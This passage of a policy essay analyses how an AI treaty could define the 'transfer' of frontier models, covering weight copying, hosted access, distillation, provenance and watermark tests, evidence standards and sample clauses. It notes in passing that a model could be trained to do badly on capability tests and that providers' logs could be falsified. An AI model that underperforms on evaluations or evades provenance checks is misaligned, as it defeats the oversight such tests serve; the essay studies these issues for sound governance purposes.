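operations, less than a thousandth of the $10^{26}$ in the withdrawn US control on weights. The student's own pretraining would add more, but could still leave it well below the limit. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards correcting this, because one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. If the teacher uses 1 trillion weights for each token, writing 150 billion tokens takes about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so even then the total rises by less than 1% of the limit. The computation that matters most is what the provider spent on training the teacher, and neither method counts it. A test of what the student can do would avoid the problem.

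The ban on assistance complements the ban on manufacture because it applies to a provider's state that knowingly helps. Together they cover both sides of licensed distillation, without blaming the provider's state when a model is distilled without permission. But in the NPT, both bans concern only weapons made by non-nuclear-weapon states.

This would be important in the dispute between the United States and China. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would have to name the states that already had frontier models, and China would almost certainly be one of them. The treaty's ban on manufacture would then not apply to China, so Moonshot could distil every American model without China breaching it. The ban on transfer would cover transfers to any recipient, including China, but it would bind the United States as the supplier. The American complaint would still be about intellectual property and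 broken contracts, unless the treaty restricted what every party could build, as MIRI's draft does.

A clearer breach could come later, when the distiller releases the student model. Moonshot announced that it would publish K3's weights on 27 July. If K3 met a treaty's definition of a frontier model and China were responsible for what its companies released, publishing K3 would be a transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", whether or not Moonshot had distilled it from Fable.

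## How to prove that a transfer took place

Nobody needs an investigation to show that a company has published a model's weights. Most other transfers would happen in private, and the accuser would have to prove that the recipient has or controls the model and that the accused state passed it on. Tests on the models can help to show what the recipient has, but showing how the recipient got it requires records, messages or witnesses.

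| Alleged conduct | What the accuser must show | Most useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a copy of the weights | The recipient's model descends from the developer's, and the state passed it on | Both weights files; transfer logs and messages | Each side has one of the files |
| Giving a host control | The host could read the weights, or run the model without the provider | Key records, logs of data leaving the site, attestation reports | The provider and the host |
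| Giving a customer control through access | The customer could use the model for dangerous purposes when the provider objected | Contracts, filter settings, customer records | The provider |
| Helping with distillation | The student learned from the teacher, and the provider's state knowingly helped | Training data, tests on the student, account records | The provider and the student's developer |

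### Copied weights when both files are available

An exact copy is the easiest to prove. Each side computes a cryptographic hash of its file, a short code that changes completely if even one number in the file changes. If the codes match, the files are identical, and neither side has had to reveal its weights. Any change to the copy prevents a match, but an inspector with both files can often still tell that they are related. For example, if the recipient has only rounded the weights to save space, each number is still close to the original.

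Fine-tuning changes the numbers less predictably. For such cases, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor. The tests rely on an accident of how training begins. A layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights, and software fills these rows with random numbers before training. Chance therefore largely decides which unit ends up doing which job. The main tests work in three steps:

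1. Match each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other.
2. Check whether the matching units are in the same positions. In a fine-tuned copy they usually are, while in unrelated models they line up no better than chance.
3. Combine the results from all the layers into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this strong if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was built by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own training. The p-value for this pair was still below $10^{-300}$. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the tests did not link them. The tests are therefore unlikely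 to link a laboratory's model to a rival's just because both used the same public data.

These p-values are exact only if both models have the same architecture, and the tests can miss a copy that someone has deliberately disguised. A more robust version works across architectures. It gave values near zero for every related pair. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its values behaved like proper p-values, but nobody has proved that they always do. It can also identify which parts of a model came from another, which would help with partial copies.

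The tests treat a distilled student as independent of its teacher because the student has its own random starting weights. This suits a treaty that bans copying but not distillation. A positive result is evidence of copied weights, unless the student and teacher started from the same base model.

Shared ancestry between two models doesn't show which came first, or whether both descend from a third. An accuser could take a rival's published model, fine-tune it and present the result as its own earlier work. Developers could guard against this by depositing a hash of each new model with a treaty body when they finish training it. Inspectors would also have to test both models against published ones that might be their common ancestor.

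Proving that one model descends from another doesn't show how the developer obtained the original. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B. Meta had published Llama 2, so Mistral could get it without a secret delivery. If the original had been a closed model, the same result would have been consistent with a gift, a sale or a theft.

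More recent work compares models using fingerprints, compact summaries computed from the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing approaches can fail to distinguish models in many questions of lineage, and proposes a fingerprint based on the geometry of the weights. *modelDNA* (2026) takes fingerprints from a sample of the weights and stores them for later comparison. A state that would never hand over a whole model might give inspectors a fingerprint, but the inspectors would have to watch the state compute it from the right file.

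### Copied weights when only outputs are available

A ministry accused of running a copied model may refuse to show anyone the model file. If inspectors can at least send prompts to the model, they can use the method for detecting fine-tuned descendants in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025).

The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its alleged parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with control models known not to be its parent. If the suspect agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester reports that the suspect is a descendant of the alleged parent.

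Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the reported descendants were real (the test's precision), and the test found 80–90% of all descendants (its recall). When the tester had a particular parent in mind, as an accuser usually would, precision was close to 100%.

These figures depend heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other, which included many specialised models. Two medical models may agree often because both learned from medical texts, and a general-purpose control won't show how much agreement is normal between unrelated medical models. Sending more prompts found more descendants but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up real similarities unrelated to ancestry. The test's 5%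 significance level limits only false matches that arise by chance.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more distinctive trace. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not remember the later texts better. If the suspect model does, it probably descends from the developer's model. The correlation with training order is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough text. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, the p-value was about $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases.

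The same test suggested, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, that the documentation of a popular research model named the wrong training data. Inspectors should therefore be careful about relying on a developer's own records of how it made a model.

This method needs the order of the developer's training data, which many companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. To use that order in a dispute, the developer would need to have deposited it before the suspect model appeared, since otherwise it could invent an order that fitted that model.

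Sometimes an accuser has only text that the suspect model has already written. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested such text by repeating the last part of the developer's training run with the data reshuffled, then checking whether the original model gave the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained versions. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but results varied widely between samples. The test can provide a useful lead, but it is weak proof for an accusation against a state.

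*Stemma* (2026) describes another test for inspectors who can prompt the suspect model but see only its text output. They also need the original model's logits. The test assumes that the suspect's provider doesn't know the prompts in advance, so inspectors would have to keep them secret, and the accused state could not check them beforehand.

### Keys, logs and attestation for hosted models

When a provider hosts its model abroad, the dispute may be about who could read or run the model, rather than whose model it is. The best evidence is then usually the provider's record of its decryption keys. A key-management system can record each release of a key, including the time, the machine that received it and the employee who approved it. If a provider gave its keys to a local partner in June, this record would show when the transfer took place, even though no weights moved that month.

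Inspectors can also check custody directly by asking the provider to withdraw the key and seeing whether the hosted model stops working at its next restart. If it still works after the restart, the host must have its own key or readable copy. If it stops, the provider controls that installation, though the host may have another copy elsewhere.

Logs of data leaving the site can reveal that a model was copied, because its weights are much larger than the text it sends to users. If 10,000 users each receive 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, the site sends out 2 megabytes a second. Copying a 1-terabyte model in 13 minutes requires sending about 1.25 gigabytes a second, more than 600 times as much. Encryption hides the file's contents but not its size. But a routine backup could produce a similar peak, so inspectors would need to compare the log with other records, including those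 of disks taken to or from the site.

Hardware attestation, a chip's signed report of the software it is running, is more useful to the defence. A complete series of reports from every server would be good evidence that the host could not read the weights on those servers, as long as nobody had broken the chips' protection. It could not prove that no copy exists on other machines. A gap in the series would justify questions but would not prove a breach, since servers also fail for ordinary reasons.

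The main weakness of all these records is that the accused state or its companies usually keep them, and a company could delete an entry or write a false one. It would be much harder to change a log unnoticed if the system sent a hash of each day's log to an inspectorate, because the changed log would no longer match its hash. The inspectorate would not have to read the logs unless a dispute arose. The hash would not expose an entry that was false from the start.

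### Customer records and query volumes

To prove that access amounted to control, an accuser needs the customer's contract and the provider's settings for that account. These would show whether the provider had removed its filters, promised uninterrupted service or agreed not to monitor use. Government letters approving the arrangement would help connect it to the state. Testing the model cannot replace these documents, because the provider uses the same weights for customers on ordinary and special terms.

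Identity records are less reliable because they show who opened an account, and that may be a reseller or a front company. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that providers mainly detect distillation through signals such as request metadata and links between internet addresses. These signals can connect accounts whose holders claim to be unrelated, but outsiders can't check the connection without the provider's logs.

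A large number of queries proves little by itself. A company whose 10,000 employees each send 50 requests a day will send 13 million in 26 working days, as many as Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in its February 2026 report. The content and pattern of the requests are better evidence, but only if the provider still has the records. The 30-day retention that Anthropic required for Fable 5 may be long enough to catch an attacker, but a dispute between states can take years.

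### Tests that look for a student's teacher

The strongest evidence of distillation would be the student model's training data. If inspectors found thousands of long answers in it that matched the provider's logs word for word, there would be little doubt that they came from the provider's model. Laboratories seldom disclose this data, so researchers have tried to identify the teacher from the student model alone.

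In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger "teacher" models. Shared vocabulary and similar meaning did not reliably identify a copy's teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns and adjectives, worked better. A classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. But it always chose one of the five, so it would also have assigned a teacher to a model trained on none of them.

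Rawat and colleagues improved on this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate

$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss on the answers (how badly it predicts them) and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's. Suppose the loss on one teacher's answers fell from 0.80 to 0.50 between versions, while the loss on another's fell from 0.70 to 0.60. The scores are 0.30 and 0.10, so the student has moved further towards the first teacher. The test reports distillation if the gap between the top two scores, here 0.20, is significantly above a threshold set on models whose history is known.

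The test was almost perfect when the true teacher was certain to be among the candidates. It chose correctly from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled, and from ten for seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1. But an accuser usually has to show that there was a teacher at all, which proved harder:

| How the researchers set the threshold | Students correctly linked to their teacher | Wrong teacher named when the true one was missing |
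|---|---|---|
| Using other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Without any students of the true teacher | Similar | 5 of 19 |
| Using other public students of R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

A provider could avoid the poor result in the second row by distilling a few students from its own model and using them to set the threshold. Similarly, Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. In a small trial with one teacher, their test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%.

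Both methods work best when the teacher writes out its reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues ran the test on only R1's final answers, it never identified R1 as the teacher. The test also detected only one of the seven students of a teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning. This is a serious limitation because many commercial providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning. A provider could give inspectors the full reasoning, but a student that never saw it could not have learned from it directly.

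The test also needs the student's logits and a suitable earlier version. The researchers found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from R1, and that R1 might have learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier QwQ model. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, they had no suitable earlier version and could reach no firm conclusion. They describe these findings as preliminary. One of the researchers works for OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so a Chinese laboratory would have reason to ask for an independent repeat of the test.

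### Marks in the teacher's outputs

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by putting a statistical mark in its model's answers. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing ways of detecting distillation often rely on such marks. In a common version, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" list and the rest, and the division changes depending on the short stretch of text just before. The provider's model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a model trained on its answers picks up a weaker form of the same bias.

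To test a suspect, the provider gives it $n$ pieces of text and measures $g$, the average probability that its next token is green. If green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, an unrelated model should score about $\gamma$. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give an upper limit for the p-value:

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If half the tokens are green and the suspect model chooses green 52% of the time over 10,000 texts, $p$ is about 0.0003. With 1,000 texts, the same preference gives a $p$ of 0.45, which is too high to count as evidence. The test works with text alone, but access to the suspect model's token probabilities makes it more precise.

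Strong marks make the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss of quality by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn from. In one comparison on school mathematics problems, where the teacher was equally accurate under both methods, their method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the older method gave 0.09. Even 0.01 is modest evidence for an international accusation, though testing more text could strengthen it.

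The provider must have chosen its key before the student trained, because a provider that tried 1,000 keys afterwards could expect about one to give a p-value near 0.001 by chance. Depositing a hash of the key in advance would rule this out. The mark can't show how the student's developer obtained the answers, since a student trained on marked answers that someone had posted publicly could carry it too.

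### How many innocent models a test would accuse

A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false accusations if few of the models it checks are guilty. Suppose an inspectorate checks 1,000 models for signs of one American teacher, and 10 of them really learned from it. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the level in Chen and Du's trial, the number of innocent models accused is

$$990 \times 0.02 \approx 20$$

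Even if the test catches all 10 guilty models, about two-thirds of its accusations are false. If the inspectorate checks each model against ten possible teachers without adjusting for the number of teachers, and the errors are independent, the chance of falsely accusing an innocent model rises to 18%, which means about 181 false accusations. Rawat and colleagues therefore correct for the number of candidates.

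The real false-positive rate may also be higher than an experiment suggests. A test with a true false-positive rate of 15% would still produce no false accusations in 19 trials about one time in 20. The precision that Nikolić and colleagues reported would not carry over to an inspectorate's work, because 383 of the 531 models in their larger set were descendants of others, a far higher share than an inspectorate would expect to find.

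There is almost no risk of false accusation when an inspectorate is testing for copied weights and has the files. It can require a p-value below one in a billion, and the test would still have easily identified the descendants of Llama 2. At that threshold, testing 990 unrelated models would produce an average of about 0.000001 false accusations.

### Why distillation is harder to prove between states

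A treaty that counts distillation as transfer would have to allow weaker proof than one that covers only copying. Copied weights match the original in thousands of arbitrary details that independent training would not reproduce, but a distilled model resembles the original only in its behaviour. That resemblance can have innocent causes, such as similar training data or AI-written text from the web.

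A positive test also doesn't show how much the student gained. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a small student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers, and no sensible treaty would treat 32 answers as the transfer of a frontier model. The tests also can't show whether the provider agreed to the distillation, which determines whether its state has assisted anyone.

The provider is usually best placed to prove distillation, because it has the account records. When the United States accused Moonshot in July 2026, for example, the relevant records belonged to an American company. If a treaty counted distillation as a transfer, the US government would have good reason to withhold such records, because they would be evidence of its own breach. In licensed distillation, the provider and the student model's developer cooperate willingly, and a third state that complained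 might have no access to the logs or the student model.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state's control of its own territory prevents direct proof. But the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. An ancestry test that compares two models' weights could meet that standard for showing that one descends from the other. A distillation test that wrongly flags one in 50 models that were not distilled could not meet it alone, but could justify asking to see the suspected student model's training data.

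## How to draft the definition

A definition of transfer should cover the most important ways of passing on a model, and it should describe acts that an accuser could prove. The published drafts of AI treaties give limited help because they mostly restrict how states build models and contain little about how states might pass them on.

### What the published drafts restrict

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) comes closest to a non-transfer clause. Article II(1) of that draft requires each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a threshold of $10^{24}$ operations. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, restricts the transfer of chips and the sharing of research but has no clause on passing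 trained models to others.

| Draft and article | What a party must do | Effect on passing on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, II(1) | Prohibit systems above $10^{24}$ operations, including their transfer | Covers weights; unclear on access; covers distillation only if the student is above the threshold |
| Miotti, II(4) | Prohibit the development and use of human-level AI | None, because it leaves out transfer |
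| Miotti, IV(1) | Plan how to stop a dangerous model from proliferating | Gives withdrawing API access as an example |
| MIRI, I | Not develop or deploy superintelligence, or permit others to | None for existing models |
| MIRI, IV | Ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and report those above $10^{22}$ | Covers distillation only as a large training run |
| MIRI, VI | Get authorisation before transferring AI chips or the equipment that makes them | None; it covers hardware only |
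| MIRI, VIII | Not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research | Covers new methods, but not trained models |
| MIRI, XIII | Accept that it gets access to other parties' models only if their owners agree | Leaves owners free to give access |

Neither draft defines transfer, and neither uses "directly or indirectly" in its articles, although MIRI's commentary quotes the phrase from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

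Miotti's Article IV suggests that access can spread a model, since it treats withdrawing access as a way to stop proliferation. But the article uses the word "proliferation", so a state could reply that "transfer" means something narrower. Whether "transfer" includes access matters less for models above the threshold than it would in the NPT, because Article II(1) also bans possessing and using them, so no state could lawfully have one to pass on. The gap is more serious below the threshold. A state that already had a human-level model trained with $10^{23}$ operations would have to stop using it under Article II(4), but could apparently still send the weights abroad.

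MIRI probably left out a non-transfer clause because its draft treaty is meant to take effect before anyone has built a truly dangerous model. The commentary acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using weights that developers have already published, and that a treaty would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running. The notes to Article VI suggest an optional ban on API access for non-parties. If states agree on a treaty only after dangerous models exist, they will need rules on transferring those models.

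The MIRI draft also leaves most distillation unregulated. Suppose a laboratory trains a 32-billion-weight model on 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through the answers takes

$$6 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10} \times 4 \times 10^{9} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. The laboratory could go through the whole set 13 times without reaching the $10^{22}$ operations at which it has to report the run. Article VIII might restrict research into better ways to distil, but using a known method is not research.

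*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same gap, although it bans more kinds of research. Other proposals may cover transfer more fully, but it does not seem to have been a main concern. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 under headings such as risk thresholds, audits and verification, and none of its headings concerns transfer.

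Drafters can define "transfer" in at least five ways. The sample wordings below are illustrations. Each assumes that an annex lists the covered models, that "foreign recipient" means anyone outside the party's jurisdiction or anyone acting for them, and that the ban includes passing a model through an intermediary if the sender knew where it was going or avoided finding out.

### Defining transfer by copies of the weights

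For example, the definition could read, "'Transfer' means giving a foreign recipient a readable copy of all or most of a covered model's weights, even if the copy is compressed or modified. A recipient has a readable copy once it has both the file and the means to decrypt it."

Belfield already uses "transfer" roughly this way. He describes two ways a project could share a jointly built model with partner countries. It could give users direct API access, or it could transfer the model to a licensed entity in each country, which would then sell access.

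This definition's main advantage is that inspectors can prove a breach by comparing two files, with almost no risk of a false accusation. It also does not restrict ordinary API access, so companies and their governments would have little reason to oppose it.

A definition that covers only copying most of a model's weights fails when a recipient can get what it wants without a copy. A government that wanted to arm an ally could sell it unlimited use of a model with no safeguards, running on servers in the seller's own country, and would not need to hide the contract. This failure would lead to disputes in which both sides agree on all the facts, including that no file moved, but one side is still alarmed. The word "most" also excludes an adapter, even one that turns a harmless published model into a dangerous one.

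### Defining it by control

> *Illustration:* "Transfer" means giving a foreign recipient the power to use a covered model for a dangerous purpose over the objection of the provider or its government, whether or not any weights move.

A definition based on control over the model's use is closer to the purpose of the NPT. It covers a delivered copy, because the sender can no longer stop the recipient from using it. It also covers an ally with unlimited use of the model and a foreign ministry that holds administrative rights to a server in Virginia. It excludes ordinary chat users because they have no such control.

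A definition based on control is hard to apply because control comes in degrees and most of the evidence is in the provider's contracts and settings. A state could keep a formal veto that it did not intend to use or could not use in time. Other governments would notice only if they saw that the provider had never refused a request or suspended the account, and even then the reason might be that the customer had behaved well.

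Miotti's Article IV requires states to regularly test their plans for stopping a dangerous model from spreading. A treaty that defines transfer by control could require similar drills for the most sensitive customers, with inspectors present. If the provider took two days to cut off an account that could do serious damage in an afternoon, the customer had control of the model, whatever the contract said. A successful drill would be weaker evidence that the provider had control, since the provider would have known the drill was coming.

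### Defining it by the amount of access

The definition could read, "'Transfer' means giving a foreign recipient more use of a covered model in any 12-month period than Annex B allows. A recipient that can run the model without the provider has unlimited use."

A definition based on a token limit needs less judgement than a test of control, because providers already count tokens to bill their customers. The American rule on remote access to chips also depends on a numerical limit.

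Suppose Annex B sets the limit at 1 trillion output tokens a year. If a foreign company's 10,000 employees each send 50 requests a day and each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the company uses about 130 billion tokens in 260 working days, well below the limit. A state laboratory that runs 5,000 copies of the model around the clock, each producing 50 tokens a second, uses about 8 trillion a year, well above it.

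But the limit would not stop distillation, because the 800,000 answers in the earlier example total only 4 billion tokens. If the parties lowered the limit enough to catch that, the company with 10,000 employees would exceed it more than 30 times over, so no single limit can both allow ordinary business use and stop distillation. The amount of use is also a poor measure of danger when a customer can use the model without safeguards, since one well-chosen attack may need very few tokens.

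Customers would try to split their use across accounts and resellers, so the annex would have to apply the limit to the combined use of everyone acting for the same recipient. If use on many accounts stopped just short of the limit, or ordinary companies kept asking for exemptions, the parties would know that the limit was wrong.

### Defining it by the capability acquired

> *Illustration:* "Transfer" means any act through which a foreign recipient acquires a model that reaches the level in Annex C on the tests listed there, if the recipient would not otherwise have acquired such a model at that time.

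This definition addresses the danger that a non-transfer clause is meant to limit. It covers copies, adapters, distillation and any new method with the same result. It does not cover access, because a customer with access does not acquire a model.

A capability definition depends on facts that are very hard to establish, such as what the recipient would have had otherwise. Whether the United States had breached the treaty would depend on how much of K3's performance is due to distillation, which is disputed. The definition would also make the provider's state responsible for covert distillation, unless it required the state to have acted knowingly.

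The other problem is the tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can change a model's score a lot, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also report Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. A recipient could also train its model to do badly on the listed tests. Two competent inspectorates might test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, which would be a clear sign that the definition was not working.

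### Writing a separate duty for each act

The NPT itself does not rely on one word, since it bans transfer and assistance separately. An AI treaty could take this further:

> In this illustrative clause, each party shall:
>
> 1. not give a foreign recipient control over a covered model, a readable copy of its weights, or the last part needed to complete one;
> 2. require a licence before a company gives a foreign state body more use than Annex B allows, or gives any foreign recipient use without safeguards;
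> 3. not knowingly help a foreign recipient to make a covered model, including by licensing outputs for training;
> 4. require its developers to secure their weights, and report thefts and any copies kept abroad; and
> 5. prohibit its developers from distilling another party's covered models without permission, and require them to look for attempts to distil their own.

Each duty can have its own standard of proof and consequences. A state that reports a theft has kept its promise rather than admitted a breach. The duty on distillation also applies to states that already have frontier models, unlike a ban on manufacture copied from the NPT.

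MIRI's Article VIII is a useful template for the wording. Its ban on helping with prohibited research lists acts including funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. According to the commentary, a detailed list keeps each state responsible when the work is divided, as when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A transfer could easily be divided the same way, with the model, its keys and its customers in different countries.

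The disadvantage of a longer definition is that negotiators would have five things to argue about and might drop the harder ones to reach agreement, which could leave little more than a ban on copies. States could also argue about which duty applies. Use without safeguards is banned if the customer has control, but needs only a licence if the provider can intervene in time. A government that wanted to help an ally would describe every arrangement as needing only a licence, so a long series of licences for the same foreign laboratory would be a warning sign.

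### Ten cases under the five definitions

The table assumes that the recipient is a foreign state with no frontier model of its own, or someone working for that state. Whenever the provider runs the model, its safeguards stay on. The customer already has the base weights, so the adapter completes a covered model. In the licensed case, the provider's government approves the sale of 50 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 250 billion tokens in total. The student model reaches the level in Annex C in both the licensed and covert cases. The limit on access is 1 trillion tokens a year.

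| Case | Copies | Control | Access | Capability | Separate duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Copy sent through a third state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Weights abroad, provider's keys | No | No, while the protection holds | Only above the limit | No | Allowed, but reported; a licence above the limit |
| Weights abroad, host's keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
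| Ordinary chat | No | No | No | No | Allowed |
| Guaranteed bulk access for a state laboratory | No | No, while the provider can stop it | Yes | Only if the laboratory builds a covered model with it | Needs a licence; banned if knowingly given to help build a covered model |
| Fine-tuning, weights kept by the provider | No | No | Only above the limit | No | Allowed up to the limit |
| Downloaded adapter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned |
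| Licensed distillation | No | No | No | Yes | Banned |
| Covert distillation | No | No | No, if each recipient stays below the limit | Yes, although the provider was deceived | No breach by the provider's state if its developers looked for it |

All five definitions give the same results for delivered copies, the third state, the host's keys and ordinary chat, so negotiators could settle these cases quickly. Of the four single tests, the control definition gives the most sensible results, but it doesn't cover licensed distillation, in which one government knowingly helps another build a frontier model. The capability definition covers that case, but it also makes the provider's state responsible when someone deceives the provider.

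Separate duties work better than a single definition of "transfer" because some of these acts should be banned and others only monitored. If a treaty can have only one definition, it should probably base it on control and state that anyone with a readable copy of the model has control.

### What a definition costs if it is too broad or too narrow

None of the sample definitions covers ordinary chat, but a drafter could easily write one that does. If transfer meant "making a covered model available to a foreign person", every chat session with a foreign user would be a breach. To comply, a provider would have to identify all its users or shut everyone out, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

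Most states would probably ignore a clause that counted foreign chat access as transfer. An ignored rule would be worse than no rule on chat, because the parties' later practice can affect what a treaty means. If every party openly tolerated foreign access for ten years, a state accused of giving an ally unrestricted use of a model could argue that the parties had agreed to treat access as lawful.

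If every party breaches the clause, any of them can choose whom to accuse. In MIRI's draft, the governing council can respond to a violation by calling for sanctions, requiring a state to give up AI hardware, or recommending "Protective Actions", which may include cyber operations and military strikes. Because the penalties can be this severe, the definition should make clear whether selling a subscription abroad is a violation.

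If the definition is too narrow, states can comply with the treaty while dangerous abilities spread. They would also have a reason to use the methods it leaves out, such as guaranteeing unrestricted access to a model instead of selling its weights. This mistake may be harder to undo than making the definition too broad, because the parties can stop enforcing a broad rule but can't recall a student model that a laboratory has already distilled.

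*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a similar choice about when to relax limits on AI training. A condition that accurately reflects the danger is usually harder to verify than a simple one, and companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the condition whether or not doing so serves its purpose. Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability in an example where the parties are the NATO states and China.

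Narrower terms seem better for the central ban on transfer, because an accusation of breach has to convince governments that would rather not believe it. Duties to license and report can use broader terms, since a mistake there leads to a dispute over paperwork, not to sanctions.

### Agreed interpretations and annexes

The parties could attach an agreed interpretation to the treaty that lists the ten cases with the answer to each. If all the parties adopt the list when they conclude the treaty, Article 31 of the Vienna Convention makes it part of the context for interpreting the text. The private American answers about stationing never had this status under the NPT.

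Agreed statements can cause disputes of their own. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had one on systems that used new physical principles. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the statement permitted developing and testing space-based lasers, which earlier administrations had understood the treaty to ban. Examples are safer than general statements about future technology because they are harder to reinterpret.

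Numbers belong in an annex that the parties can change without amending the treaty. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model as capable as one trained with $10^{24}$ operations today will need only

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

operations in two years. Miotti's draft provides for a review of the threshold at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Heim and Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The NPT's parties, by contrast, have never amended it.

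In both versions of MIRI's text, the head of the technical body can change certain limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, the council has 15 members, who try to agree for 24 hours and then decide by majority. In the later version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

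A veto over changes to the annex on transfer would let either country protect its own exports indefinitely. But if a majority could change the annex, other states could vote to close a leading supplier's market, so the supplier might refuse to join. A reasonable compromise would let a majority tighten a limit for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and require the main suppliers' consent to extend it.

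The annex should contain only the list of covered models, the limit on access, the tests and the security standards. The forbidden acts, the recipients and the required knowledge should stay in the treaty itself. Otherwise a technical committee could turn a lawful sale into a breach without any government agreeing to the change.

### Exceptions for testing and licensed recipients

Safety testers often need a model without its safeguards, to learn what it could do if someone removed them. If the testers work for a foreign government, giving them that model can look just like a transfer of control. Miotti's draft has a similar problem. It provides for an international agency to research very powerful systems, but Article II(1) makes no exception for giving the agency such a system.

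MIRI's draft provides for testing, but its articles conflict. Article IV requires a party to give the technical body checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a monitored training run on request, including the finished model. Article X requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. But under Article XIII, parties do not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If a checkpoint counts as information, the United States and China would be entitled to a copy of any model a French developer handed over for testing. The earlier version avoided this because its agency could share information about a declared training run only if it found a violation.

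An exception could prevent both problems:

> *Illustration:* Giving a testing body listed in Annex D access to a covered model for safety testing is not a transfer if the provider or the inspectorate controls the machines, no copy of the weights leaves them, the access ends within 90 days, and nobody uses the outputs to train another model.

A state could still disguise ordinary supply as testing. The time limit makes this harder, and inspectors could compare the number of requests with the number the declared tests require. Without these conditions, the exception would permit the unrestricted access that the control definition bans.

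A treaty that shares the benefits of AI would also need an exception for licensed recipients. Belfield's plan to send a jointly built model to a licensed entity in each partner country would breach a ban on transfer to "any recipient whatsoever". The exception could name the entities in an annex, require them to meet the security standard, and forbid them from passing on the weights.

The treaty should exempt models whose weights were public when it entered into force, because banning the transfer of weights that anyone can already download would make little sense. The exemption needs this cut-off date because a developer could otherwise escape the ban by publishing its model.
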